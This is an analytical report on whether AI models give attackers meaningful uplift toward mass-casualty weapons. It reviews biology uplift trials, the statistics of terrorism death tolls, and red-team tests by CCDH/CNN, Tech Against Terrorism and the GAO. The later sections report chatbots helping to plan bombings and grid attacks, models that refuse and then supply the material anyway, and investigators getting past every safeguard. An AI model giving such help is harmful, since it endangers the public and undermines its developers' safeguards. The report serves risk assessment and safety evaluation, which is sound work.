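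## Whether AI help gives novices mass-casualty weapons

A small group would probably have to load a drone swarm with something much deadlier than explosives to kill thousands of people. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but still fell far short of mass killing with chemical and biological weapons. AI companies now worry that a chatbot could help people with much less training kill more people than the group did.

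### Knowledge and the other barriers

To make a mass-casualty weapon, a novice needs materials and the practical skill to handle them, as well as good instructions. Suppliers and governments monitor some of these materials. The novice must then produce enough of a working weapon, which is harder than producing a sample, and deliver it to many people. All of this may take months, and the novice must avoid detection throughout. For nuclear weapons, the materials are so hard to get that advice from a chatbot hardly matters. Most research on AI and mass-casualty weapons therefore concerns biology, where skill is a larger part of the difficulty.

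Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting past each of six barriers: knowledge, materials, skill, production, delivery and secrecy. The chance of getting past all six is about 1 in 1,400. If AI supplied perfect knowledge and nothing else, that chance would rise to about 1 in 400. If AI instead raised the chance at each barrier from 30 to 42 per cent, the overall chance would rise to about 1 in 180. These figures are invented, and AI probably can't help equally with every barrier. But they illustrate why a small gain in practical skill could matter if similar gains occurred at the other barriers, and why a large gain in knowledge alone may matter less than it seems.

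### The laboratory trial

By early 2025, language models were very good at answering written questions about biology. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The article is by one of the researchers who later tested whether such answers help beginners in a real laboratory.

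*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The participants worked on five harmless tasks, three of which together resembled the central part of making a virus. They received a goal for each task but no instruction in how to reach it, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

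The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five with the internet alone (6.6 per cent) did so. With so few successes, AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between.

Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because the tasks proved much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't show that AI made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues, who argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect a safety trial should reliably detect. Hong and colleagues' results do make an effect that large unlikely for these tasks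 and models.

AI looked more useful on some of the secondary measures, above all in a task that required participants to keep cells alive and growing:

| Measure | With AI | Internet alone | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |
| Cell-growing task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.06 |
| Cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.03 |

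The P value is the probability of seeing at least this large an advantage for the AI group if AI made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the last row is statistically significant. With several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one such result could easily appear by chance. But the AI group also succeeded at the task in that row about six days earlier, which makes a real benefit more likely.

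When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter summary from Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, gives the count as 16 of 17, so the result depends partly on how the work is divided. Both counts seem more conclusive than they are, because a person who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so an advantage at the start of a task can carry through to the later steps.

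### What beginners could and couldn't learn

The participants with AI sent it an average of 23 prompts a day, but they grew less convinced that it was helping between the second week and the eighth. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI placed their first orders sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the right things. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

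The popularity of YouTube makes sense if the main obstacle was a lack of tacit knowledge. Videos can show a beginner how an experienced person holds a tool or what healthy cells look like, which are hard to put into words. Hong and colleagues had expected the cell-growing task to be difficult because it seemed to need a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Lacking tacit knowledge slows people down, but eight weeks of practice with videos can make up for some of it.

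The participants had advantages that an attacker would lack. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project, produce anything in quantity or hide what they were doing. But an attacker could study at night, spend a year on the work and pay a friend to help, which the participants could not. Completing the three tasks would not have made anyone able to build a weapon. A more determined person might also complete them even if a participant could not do so in eight weeks.

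### Why written tests show larger gains

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), also from February 2026, reported a far larger effect on work that people can do entirely on a computer. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered questions from six tests over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with AI. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program usually did one longer task each, with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

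The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI beat experts without AI on three of the four tests the experts had taken. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this doesn't show that the novices knew more. Only ten people supplied the answers for six of the eight tests, which is a small basis for a claim about novices in general.

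The figure of 4.16 probably compares odds rather than scores, since the largest gain Zhang and colleagues describe on any single test was about fourfold. If a novice got 10 per cent of the answers right without AI, multiplying the odds by 4.16 would raise the score to about 32 per cent, or roughly three times as many right answers.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar effect on written plans. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that non-experts' odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the AI group would have. The institute also tested some AI-written plans in a laboratory, so its scores weren't based only on how convincing the text looked. But a beginner may still fail to carry out a plan that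 works for a trained scientist.

These results differ from those of the laboratory trial in large part because, on a written test, the model can produce the whole answer and the novice only has to pass it on. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices sometimes made the answers worse. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out every instruction by hand, notice when something looks wrong and describe the problem well enough for the model to diagnose it.

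Mistakes also matter more in the lab than on a test. Someone who gets one question in twenty wrong still scores 95 per cent, but someone who makes a fatal mistake at one step in twenty finishes a 20-step procedure only about 36 per cent of the time. Reducing the error rate to one in a hundred would raise that to 82 per cent. Small improvements in a model's reliability could therefore matter a great deal in long procedures, provided that the model's errors, not the user's lab technique, cause the failures.

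The UK AI Security Institute has some evidence that language models can help novices with laboratory work. In its internal studies, novices with access to a model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link between use and success in their trial. The institute has published no success rate for a comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the model contributed. Persistence could also explain the link, since persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work.

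### From the models of 2025 to those of 2026

Most of the models in the laboratory trial were more than a year old by December 2026. GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the most harm that the best models could do.

Later models have probably overcome some of the trial's obstacles. Choosing the right materials, for example, depends largely on knowledge and calculation, and AI has improved quickly at both. SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation that tests models for their developers. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model beat every earlier model SecureBio had tested on three of four knowledge tests. People may also have become better at using AI. In the trial, 40 per cent of those with access to models never showed them a picture, although the British institute's tests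 found that by mid-2025 models could interpret laboratory photographs better than experts could.

Higher test scores don't show how much a model will help beginners, however. The models of mid-2025 already outscored most experts on written tests but gave beginners only modest help in practice. A newer, higher-scoring model might help them much more, or its extra knowledge might make little difference to people who struggle with the manual work. Automation could eventually remove part of that difficulty. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents have outperformed the median expert on laboratory-automation tasks. A beginner would still need access to the machines, which are expensive and usually belong to organisations that can see what their customers are doing.

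Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* makes a much stronger claim than the trial supports. The company wrote that this 2026 model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities "they could not find anywhere else". Anthropic based the claim on its own assessments and made it while explaining why its filters restrict biological questions. The claim doesn't include an estimate of how often a beginner would succeed.

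Few of the newer human trials could answer that question. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described an experiment in which ten novices used the company's new model, Beam, to write a plan relevant to a biological weapon, and ten others used an existing model, Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Since both groups had AI, even a much larger version of the experiment couldn't show how much either model helps compared with a search engine. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

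Trials like the one in Boston take so long that companies replace the models being tested before anyone can publish the results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how a model's test scores relate to uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. This would save a lot of time, but the predictions would be little better than guesses until researchers had run several large laboratory trials with different models.

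### Whether skilled people gain more

The best evidence on whether scientific training helps people use a model more effectively comes from the system card Anthropic released with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Anthropic asked specialists and a group of its own scientifically trained research fellows to test how far the model could help them plan a catastrophic attack. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while those who didn't carried them forward. Some errors were serious, such as quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or turned out to be guesses.

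The specialists rated most of the resulting plans as largely feasible, whereas the fellows' plans were only marginally feasible because they had significant gaps. This is consistent with skilled people getting further with the same model, but neither group attempted the task without AI, so the specialists' existing knowledge may explain the whole difference. The specialists were also rating plans they had helped to write.

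The biology specialists gave the model's help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry specialists compared it to a knowledgeable colleague, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for insights that only a world-leading expert could provide. The model rarely produced new ideas, and its assessments of its own plans were too optimistic until someone objected.

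A defensive exercise suggests that AI can partly replace specialist knowledge. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best team without one beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Five teams are too few for firm conclusions, and no team worked without AI, so the participants' opinion is the only evidence of what they could have done without it.

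An independent analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of the company's threshold for novel weapons, but criticised the evidence. Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten specialists and asked no outside organisation to check its conclusion about chemical and biological risk, although it did request such checks for some other risks. One automated test also gave human competitors perhaps two to ten times the resources it gave the model, which could make the model look weaker than it is.

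Comparisons with a control group suggest that AI helps experts, at least with written work. In a trial for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates earned 64 per cent of the available marks for their plans with AI and 37 per cent with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully viable. In an earlier OpenAI trial of 50 people with doctorates and 50 students, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for those with doctorates and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

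Nobody appears to have run the equivalent of the Boston trial with skilled biologists. The nearest evidence is a demonstration by OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports that the model suggested improvements to real laboratory work. The demonstration shows that AI can be useful to people who are able to test its suggestions, but it doesn't show how much faster they worked than a similar team would have without AI.

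AI could add more to the danger by helping skilled teams than by helping novices, even if it improves novices' chances by a larger factor. In a hypothetical case, AI raises a novice's chance of success tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and doubles a skilled team's, from 10 to 20 per cent. If the attacks are equally severe, AI then adds as much expected harm to one attempt by a skilled team as to about 110 attempts by novices. Helping novices would add more to the danger only if they made far more attempts, which is possible because there are so many of them.

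State programmes are the hardest case to judge, because no government is likely to publish a trial of AI in its own weapons work. States need a chatbot's general advice least, since they already have laboratories and can train or hire specialists. But if a model can replace rare experts, as the crop exercise suggests it sometimes can, a poor or isolated state could attempt work it can't recruit specialists for. A smaller team could also make a programme easier to keep secret, and secrecy was a serious problem for the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. In June 2026, Anthropic said it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That judgement concerns teams with money and training, so it applies to a state at least as well as to a terrorist group.

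### How large the danger is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats AI's practical effect on biological and chemical weapons as uncertain, while Byman and Subrahmanian expect only modest gains for less skilled attackers. The laboratory trial supports that expectation for beginners using 2025 models. A 2024 RAND study also supports it, having found no significant difference in quality between attack plans that teams wrote with and without language models. But RAND tested much weaker models, and later studies of written work have found large gains, so its result provides little evidence about late 2026.

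Other critics think reassuring results like these come from testing the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an online commentary on the Boston trial, argues that AI will help experts before it helps novices, that help for experts matters more to the risk of human extinction, and that researchers should study realistic attackers. The argument is persuasive about who is closest to succeeding, but it also describes a much narrower danger, because experts are few and, if Amodei is right, seldom want to kill. He fears that AI will give people the ability without the training, and only trials with less skilled people can show whether that is happening.

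Professional forecasters and biology experts expected the laboratory trial to find more than it did, predicting on average that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the central tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk converged after they learned the results and saw one another's forecasts. They also thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement.

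A doubling is much less than a fivefold increase, which makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several barriers, but it would still be a very large change in the chance of a disaster that could kill millions. The forecasters were judging what such a result would imply, not measuring the effect of AI on attacks, and their record on this trial is a reason for less confidence in their estimate. A laboratory trial that compared beginners with graduate biologists, each with and without a late-2026 model, would be much better evidence of who gains the most.

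## Whether frequent small attacks or rare huge ones weigh more

If AI doubled the chance of a disaster that could kill millions, the added harm would depend on how likely the disaster was before. Doubling a negligible chance may add less harm than making thousands of ordinary attacks slightly deadlier. It is hard to compare the two using averages, because a few attacks account for a large share of all deaths from terrorism.

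### Heavy tails

Most terrorist attacks kill a few people or none, but a small number kill hundreds or thousands. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because very large values are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. The average death toll is therefore a poor guide to how many people the next attack will kill, whereas average height is a good guide to how tall the next person will be, because no adult is ten times as tall as another. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) imagined a country where people's heights were heavy-tailed but had roughly the usual average. In a population the size of America's, about 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man ever measured, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

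They analysed a database of more than 28,000 terrorist attacks between 1968 and June 2006, about 9,100 of which killed someone. These deadly attacks killed 4.35 people on average, and the worst, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749. Clauset and colleagues fitted a power law to the deadlier ones:

Frequency of attacks that kill x people ∝ x^−α

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and α is the exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with a larger share of very deadly attacks. They estimated α at 2.38 for attacks that killed at least 12 people, using maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the recorded deaths most probable. With an exponent of 2.4, attacks that kill at least 10 people are about 25 times as common as attacks that kill at least 100.

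The pattern held for different weapons and for richer and poorer countries, although the exponent varied. Guo's *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) found the same pattern in more than 30,000 attacks on cities since 2002.

Clauset and colleagues suggested a simple explanation. The longer attackers plan, the more people they could kill, but the more chances the police have to stop them. If the potential death toll grows by a steady percentage each month, and a steady share of the remaining plots fail, the death tolls of the attacks that go ahead follow a power law. The exponent is 1 plus the failure rate divided by the growth rate. AI could lower the exponent by helping attackers make faster progress before anyone notices them. A 14 per cent fall in that ratio would lower the exponent from 2.4 to 2.2.

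Clauset and colleagues call this a toy model. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) instead attributes the pattern to how terrorist cells merge and break up, which gives an exponent of 2.5. If that explanation is right, better planning advice for one cell might not change the exponent.

### The chance of an attack as large as 9/11

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how surprising the New York attack was. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed that one, and fitted curves to the other attacks that had killed at least ten people. The simplest version of their calculation has two steps:

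Chance that such an attack kills at least 2,749 people = (2,749 ÷ 10)^−1.4 ≈ 1 in 2,600

Chance of at least one among 994 such attacks = 1 − (1 − 1/2,600)^994 ≈ 32%

To allow for uncertainty, they refitted the curve to 10,000 random resamples of the records and tried two other curves with thinner tails. Their estimates of the chance of an attack that size during the 40 years ranged from 11 to 35 per cent, so they concluded that such an attack was not a statistical outlier.

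They also forecast the chance of another one between 2012 and 2021. It was 19 to 46 per cent, depending on the curve, if there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, roughly the level of 2007. It was 4 to 12 per cent with 400 attacks a year, and 64 to 94 per cent with 10,000. One decade is a poor test of these forecasts, because even at 46 per cent, such an attack is more likely not to happen.

The forecasts show that frequent attacks and huge ones are partly linked, because each attack is another chance of an extreme result. If AI made attacks more common, very deadly ones would become more common too, provided the new attackers were as capable as the existing ones.

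### How much depends on the method

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* published six replies in 2013, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. They were by Mohler; Reich and Porter; White; Gill; Schoenberg; and Cui, Rohe and Zhang.

Up to about 100 deaths, the power law fits well. Reich and Porter counted 853 attacks that killed more than 10 people and 33 that killed more than 100. The first number is 26 times the second, very close to the 25 that an exponent of 2.4 implies. It is much harder to tell whether the same curve continues into the thousands. When Reich and Porter fitted a more flexible curve, which can bend downwards, the answer depended on which attacks they counted as extreme:

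| Attacks used to fit the curve | Number | Estimated chance of an attack as large as 9/11 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 deaths | 853 | 9% |
| More than 50 deaths | 102 | 1% |
| More than 100 deaths | 33 | Almost 0 |

They doubt that 853 attacks are really comparable to 9/11, and point out that ordinary thunderstorms are a questionable guide to tropical storms.

In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard answered that a flexible curve is more likely to follow chance patterns in the data when few attacks remain, and that a simple power law gives some protection against this. They are probably right to distrust the last row, since a curve that almost rules out something that has already happened is a bad basis for a forecast. But Mohler found a similar problem when he made a simpler change, letting the 43 deadliest bombings follow their own power law. The estimated chance of a bombing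 as deadly as 9/11 fell from 37 to about 4 per cent.

The ranges around such estimates may also be too narrow. Cui and colleagues tested Clauset and Woodard's method on simulated data where they knew the right answer. In two of six tests, ranges that should have contained the right answer 90 per cent of the time did so only 64 and 71 per cent of the time.

### A worked comparison

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the world has 100 attacks a year that kill at least ten people each, with an exponent of 2.4. That is the low end of Mohler's forecast for 2012 to 2021, which was 1,000 to 3,000 such attacks over the decade. The average death toll is:

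10 × (α − 1) ÷ (α − 2) = 10 × 1.4 ÷ 0.4 = 35

This gives 3,500 expected deaths a year. Half of the attacks kill 16 people or fewer, and the very deadly ones raise the average.

AI could double the number of attempts, or it could make large attacks relatively more common by lowering the exponent to 2.2. It could also create a small yearly chance of something new, such as an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people.

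| Change | Expected deaths a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,500 | – |
| Twice as many attacks | 7,000 | 3,500 |
| Exponent falls from 2.4 to 2.2 | 6,000 | 2,500 |
| New 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 10 million deaths | 13,500 | 10,000 |
| New 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 10 million deaths | 4,500 | 1,000 |

If the pandemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, it adds more expected deaths than either of the other changes. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it adds the fewest. It adds as many as a doubling of attacks when the chance is about 1 in 2,900.

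In this example, making the tail heavier by lowering the exponent raises the average from 35 deaths to 60. It also makes attacks that kill over 1,000 people about 2.5 times as common, from one every six years to one every two and a half. Doubling the number of attacks instead would add more deaths overall but only double the number of attacks that kill over 1,000.

These results allow for bombings and shootings deadlier than any on record. With an exponent of 2.2, about a third of the expected deaths come from attacks that kill more than 3,000 people. Mohler asked whether someone with a knife or a gun could ever kill 10,000 people, let alone 100,000. If no conventional attack could kill more than 10,000, the averages would be 33 and 45, and the lower exponent would add about 1,200 deaths a year instead of 2,500.

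The example also leaves out states, which could change the ranking again. Clauset and colleagues put the exponent for wars at about 1.8, which means a much heavier tail than terrorism's. With an exponent of 2 or less, the formula gives no finite average, because the largest events dominate any total. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates that the true average severity of armed conflicts is probably at least three times the average in the historical record. If AI added a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a war that killed 10 million people, it would add 10,000 expected deaths a year, the same as the pandemic.

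### Why the record can't settle the chance of a catastrophe

A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 million deaths could not come from the terrorism data. If the power law continued that far with an exponent of 2.4, 100 attacks a year would produce such an event about once every 2.5 million years, or about once every 160,000 years with an exponent of 2.2. Anyone who thinks the chance is much higher must believe that a different process could cause it, such as a contagious pathogen that keeps spreading after the attack. Reich and Porter's remark about storms applies much more strongly here, because we can learn very little about pandemics from bombings.

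The absence of such an attack is also weak evidence about how likely one is. Fifty years without an attack would be 95 per cent likely if the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, and 99.5 per cent likely if it were 1 in 10,000. The record therefore hardly helps in choosing between two figures that put the pandemic at opposite ends of the ranking. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 with the usual 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 years without an attack, and only if the chance stayed the same throughout.

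Forecasts based on past cases can be badly wrong, and White gives an example. By 1864 nobody had assassinated a US president, so such a forecast would have predicted no assassinations over the next 40 years. Assassins then killed three of the ten presidents who served between 1865 and 1901. Schoenberg notes that forecasts can also change what people do. A government that takes a warning seriously may prevent the attack, which makes the forecast look wrong.

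There is hardly any data on chemical and biological attacks. Clauset and colleagues had only 19 that had killed or injured anyone. They estimated an exponent of 1.5 for casualties, which would make the average infinite, and they say the casualty figure for the largest attack, on the Tokyo subway, was too high. Clauset and Woodard put the chance of a chemical or biological attack as deadly as 9/11 at about 2 per cent over the 40 years, compared with 37 per cent for explosives. The figure is low mainly because chemical and biological attacks were so rare, and Amodei fears AI will make them more common by increasing the number of people capable of them.

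A change in ordinary terrorism would be easier to detect. With 500 attacks, which is five years' worth in the worked example, the statistical error in the exponent would be about 0.06, so a fall from 2.4 to 2.2 would probably show. But this assumes that attacks are independent, and they often aren't. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (Ross and Markwick, 2026) presents a model in which one extreme event makes others more likely for a while, and some clusters are worse than others. A single bad cluster could look like a lasting change, so it might take longer than five years to be sure.

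Without a useful record, researchers can only estimate each step towards a catastrophe separately. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each of nine scenarios, they estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, how often attacks succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. No single factor explained most of the increase in risk. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and experts on mass killing would have far fewer past cases to learn from than cybercrime experts do.

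### What expected deaths leave out

Terrorists want to frighten people and change what governments do, and the number of deaths is a poor measure of how well they achieve either. Gill compares two events from May 2013. Two men killed an off-duty soldier in Woolwich, in south-east London, and almost everyone in Western countries heard about it. A series of attacks in Iraq a week earlier had killed 449 people, which made the attacks 449 times as important by expected deaths, but few people in Western countries noticed.

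Attacks that frighten Western publics don't necessarily deserve more weight in the comparison. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that about 98 per cent of terrorism deaths occur in countries in conflict, where a rise in attacks may attract little attention abroad. Counting deaths at least gives a death in Iraq the same weight as one in London. Political effects need a separate assessment, because even one death can have large ones, as the Woolwich killing shows.

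Very large attacks can also have effects out of proportion to the number of deaths. Clauset and colleagues note that share prices in New York fell sharply after 9/11, whereas London's market recovered the day after the July 2005 bombings, once it was clear they were less severe than many had feared. The United States also reorganised its national security agencies after 9/11, which it might not have done after dozens of smaller attacks with the same total number of deaths.

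A count of expected deaths also leaves out a society's ability to recover. Losing 3,500 people a year for nearly 2,900 years adds up to the same 10 million deaths as the pandemic, but hospitals, food supplies and governments can keep working through the yearly losses and might not through the pandemic. The difference is greatest for events that could end civilisation, which worry Bostrom, because they would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Someone who counts those lives can reasonably give priority to preventing such an event, even if its chance is very small. The pandemic in the example would not justify that priority by itself, because it would kill a little over 0.1 per cent of the world's population.

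### Probability first or magnitude first

In his Breaking Defense article, Brobst argues for giving priority to the more probable danger, comparing the AI industry to someone who watches the sky for asteroids and falls into an open manhole. But a manhole can be far more likely to hurt someone than an asteroid and still cause less expected harm. Brobst shows that conventional attacks are more probable than AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks, but he doesn't estimate how likely the latter are, so he can't show which would cause more expected harm.

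Amodei's argument that rare, huge attacks weigh more has the opposite weakness. A modest chance of millions of deaths justifies expensive precautions, but "modest" could mean 1 in 1,000 a year or 1 in 100,000. In the worked example, the first would add 10,000 expected deaths a year and the second would add 100. The comparison should also count only the part of the chance that AI adds. If the yearly chance of a pandemic attack was already 1 in 1,000 and AI raised it by a tenth, AI would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, fewer than if it doubled the number of ordinary attacks.

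Kempkey and colleagues are more confident that AI will raise the attempt and success rates than that it will raise severity. This doesn't settle whether to put probability first, because they are judging only the direction of each change, not its size, and an unlikely increase in severity could be enormous.

Brobst makes a better argument when he observes that the companies have done much less about conventional attacks. Priorities should depend on what the next precaution would achieve as well as on the size of the danger. Suppose a company could spend the same money either to prevent 20 per cent of the deaths from ordinary attacks or to remove 5 per cent of the risk from a pandemic with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. The first option would save an expected 700 lives a year and the second 500, even though the pandemic is the larger danger. If the money could remove 10 per cent of the pandemic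 risk, the second option would save 1,000.

Giving priority to rare, huge attacks therefore makes sense for someone who thinks that AI adds at least 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and that precautions can remove a fair share of that added risk, but someone who puts the increase at 1 in 100,000 would need a further reason, such as the belief that civilisation might not recover.

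## Whether safeguards, access limits and defences keep up

Precautions against AI-assisted violence have to work against people trying to get round them. They also have to be ready before attackers can download an equally capable model that nobody supervises. Three organisations have posed as would-be attackers to test how chatbots respond.

### Three tests of chatbots

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. The researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and used 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios resembled real American and European attacks, including school shootings, stabbings, assassinations and bombings. The questions contained clues to what the user wanted to do.

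Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 per cent of the time. Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not. Claude was also the only one that consistently tried to talk the user out of violence, doing so in 76 per cent of its responses. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases. Lone attackers have so far seemed to gain more from encouragement than from technical advice, so whether a chatbot encourages or discourages violence may matter more than how often it helps.

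Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist activity to 27 models and published the results in July 2026. It judged that about a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what is easy to find with a web search. The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of responses they began with a refusal and then supplied the material anyway, so judging responses only by their opening words would make the models seem safer than they are. They refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives or getting guns.

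The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in the spring of 2026 and published the results that November in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to help plan a bombing meant to kill many people, and the other two to help plan an attack on the electricity grid. All four produced a plan with specific targets in under 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, for instance by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them each time.

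They then checked parts of the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. One was a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). To prevent misuse, the published report leaves out sensitive details and doesn't reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

| Test by | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
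| CCDH and CNN | 10 chatbots, 18 scenarios, accounts of supposed 13-year-olds | 8 of 10 helped in more than half of responses |
| Tech Against Terrorism | 27 models, almost 2,500 single questions in English | About a third of responses gave usable help |
| GAO | 4 chatbots, one test of each, under 12 hours | All 4 produced a feasible plan |

The results aren't comparable, because a helpful reply to one question is much less than a complete plan. Each test also has its own weakness. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes the CCDH's findings as "limited in their scope and statistical rigor", though still alarming. Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative minimum because it covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse it has identified and asked single questions, whereas a real user can keep a conversation going. GAO ran one test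 of each chatbot, which is too few to estimate how often such attempts work. Even if each attempt had only a 50% chance of success, all four would succeed one time in 16.

### What the companies replied

Meta told reporters it had taken steps to fix the problems the CCDH found, while Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models with better safety features. Character.AI said it tells users all its conversations are fictional, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. That is a weak answer, since a teenager can know a character is invented and still welcome its encouragement.

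All four companies in the government's test told the GAO that they continually test and update their safeguards and had improved them since the spring. Anthropic acknowledged that determined users could get past AI safeguards, and Google and OpenAI noted that the investigators had used earlier models, according to WMRN's *AI Chatbots Generate Terror Plans, GAO Report Finds* (2026).

The point about earlier models is fair, but companies can make it about almost any published test, because they release models faster than outsiders can report on them. Running the same questions on each new model at release would show whether the safeguards had improved. WMRN reports that the GAO made no recommendations, but Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans to hold hearings in January.

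### What a harmful answer shows about uplift

A harmful answer shows that a safeguard failed, but not that the user gained an ability. The same information may be easy to find elsewhere, the answer may be wrong, or the user may be unable to act on it.

The government investigators dealt with one of these doubts by having experts check the plans. They accepted that the information wasn't new but claimed, according to GAO's summary, that the chatbots assembled it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". That would be a real gain in speed, but nobody did the same work with a search engine for comparison, so the size of the gain is an estimate. The investigators could also call on experts to tell a good plan from a bad one, which a novice can't do.

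It is also unclear how much those weeks matter to an attacker. Reading attracts little attention, whereas many of the American jihadist plots that START examined ended when the plotters tried to get weapons. Faster research doesn't reduce that risk. Saving time could matter more to an impulsive person who would otherwise lose interest after a few days of reading, in which case AI would mainly raise the attempt rate.

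Tech Against Terrorism's standard, whether a chatbot gives help beyond a web search, comes closer to measuring uplift, but its researchers applied it to written answers, not to what people could do with them. Unlike the laboratory trial in Boston, none of the three tests compared people with and without AI. That trial found much smaller gains than tests of written work had suggested. A bomb is simpler than a virus, so the gap between a good written plan and a working weapon may be smaller for bombs, but the chatbot tests can't show how much smaller.

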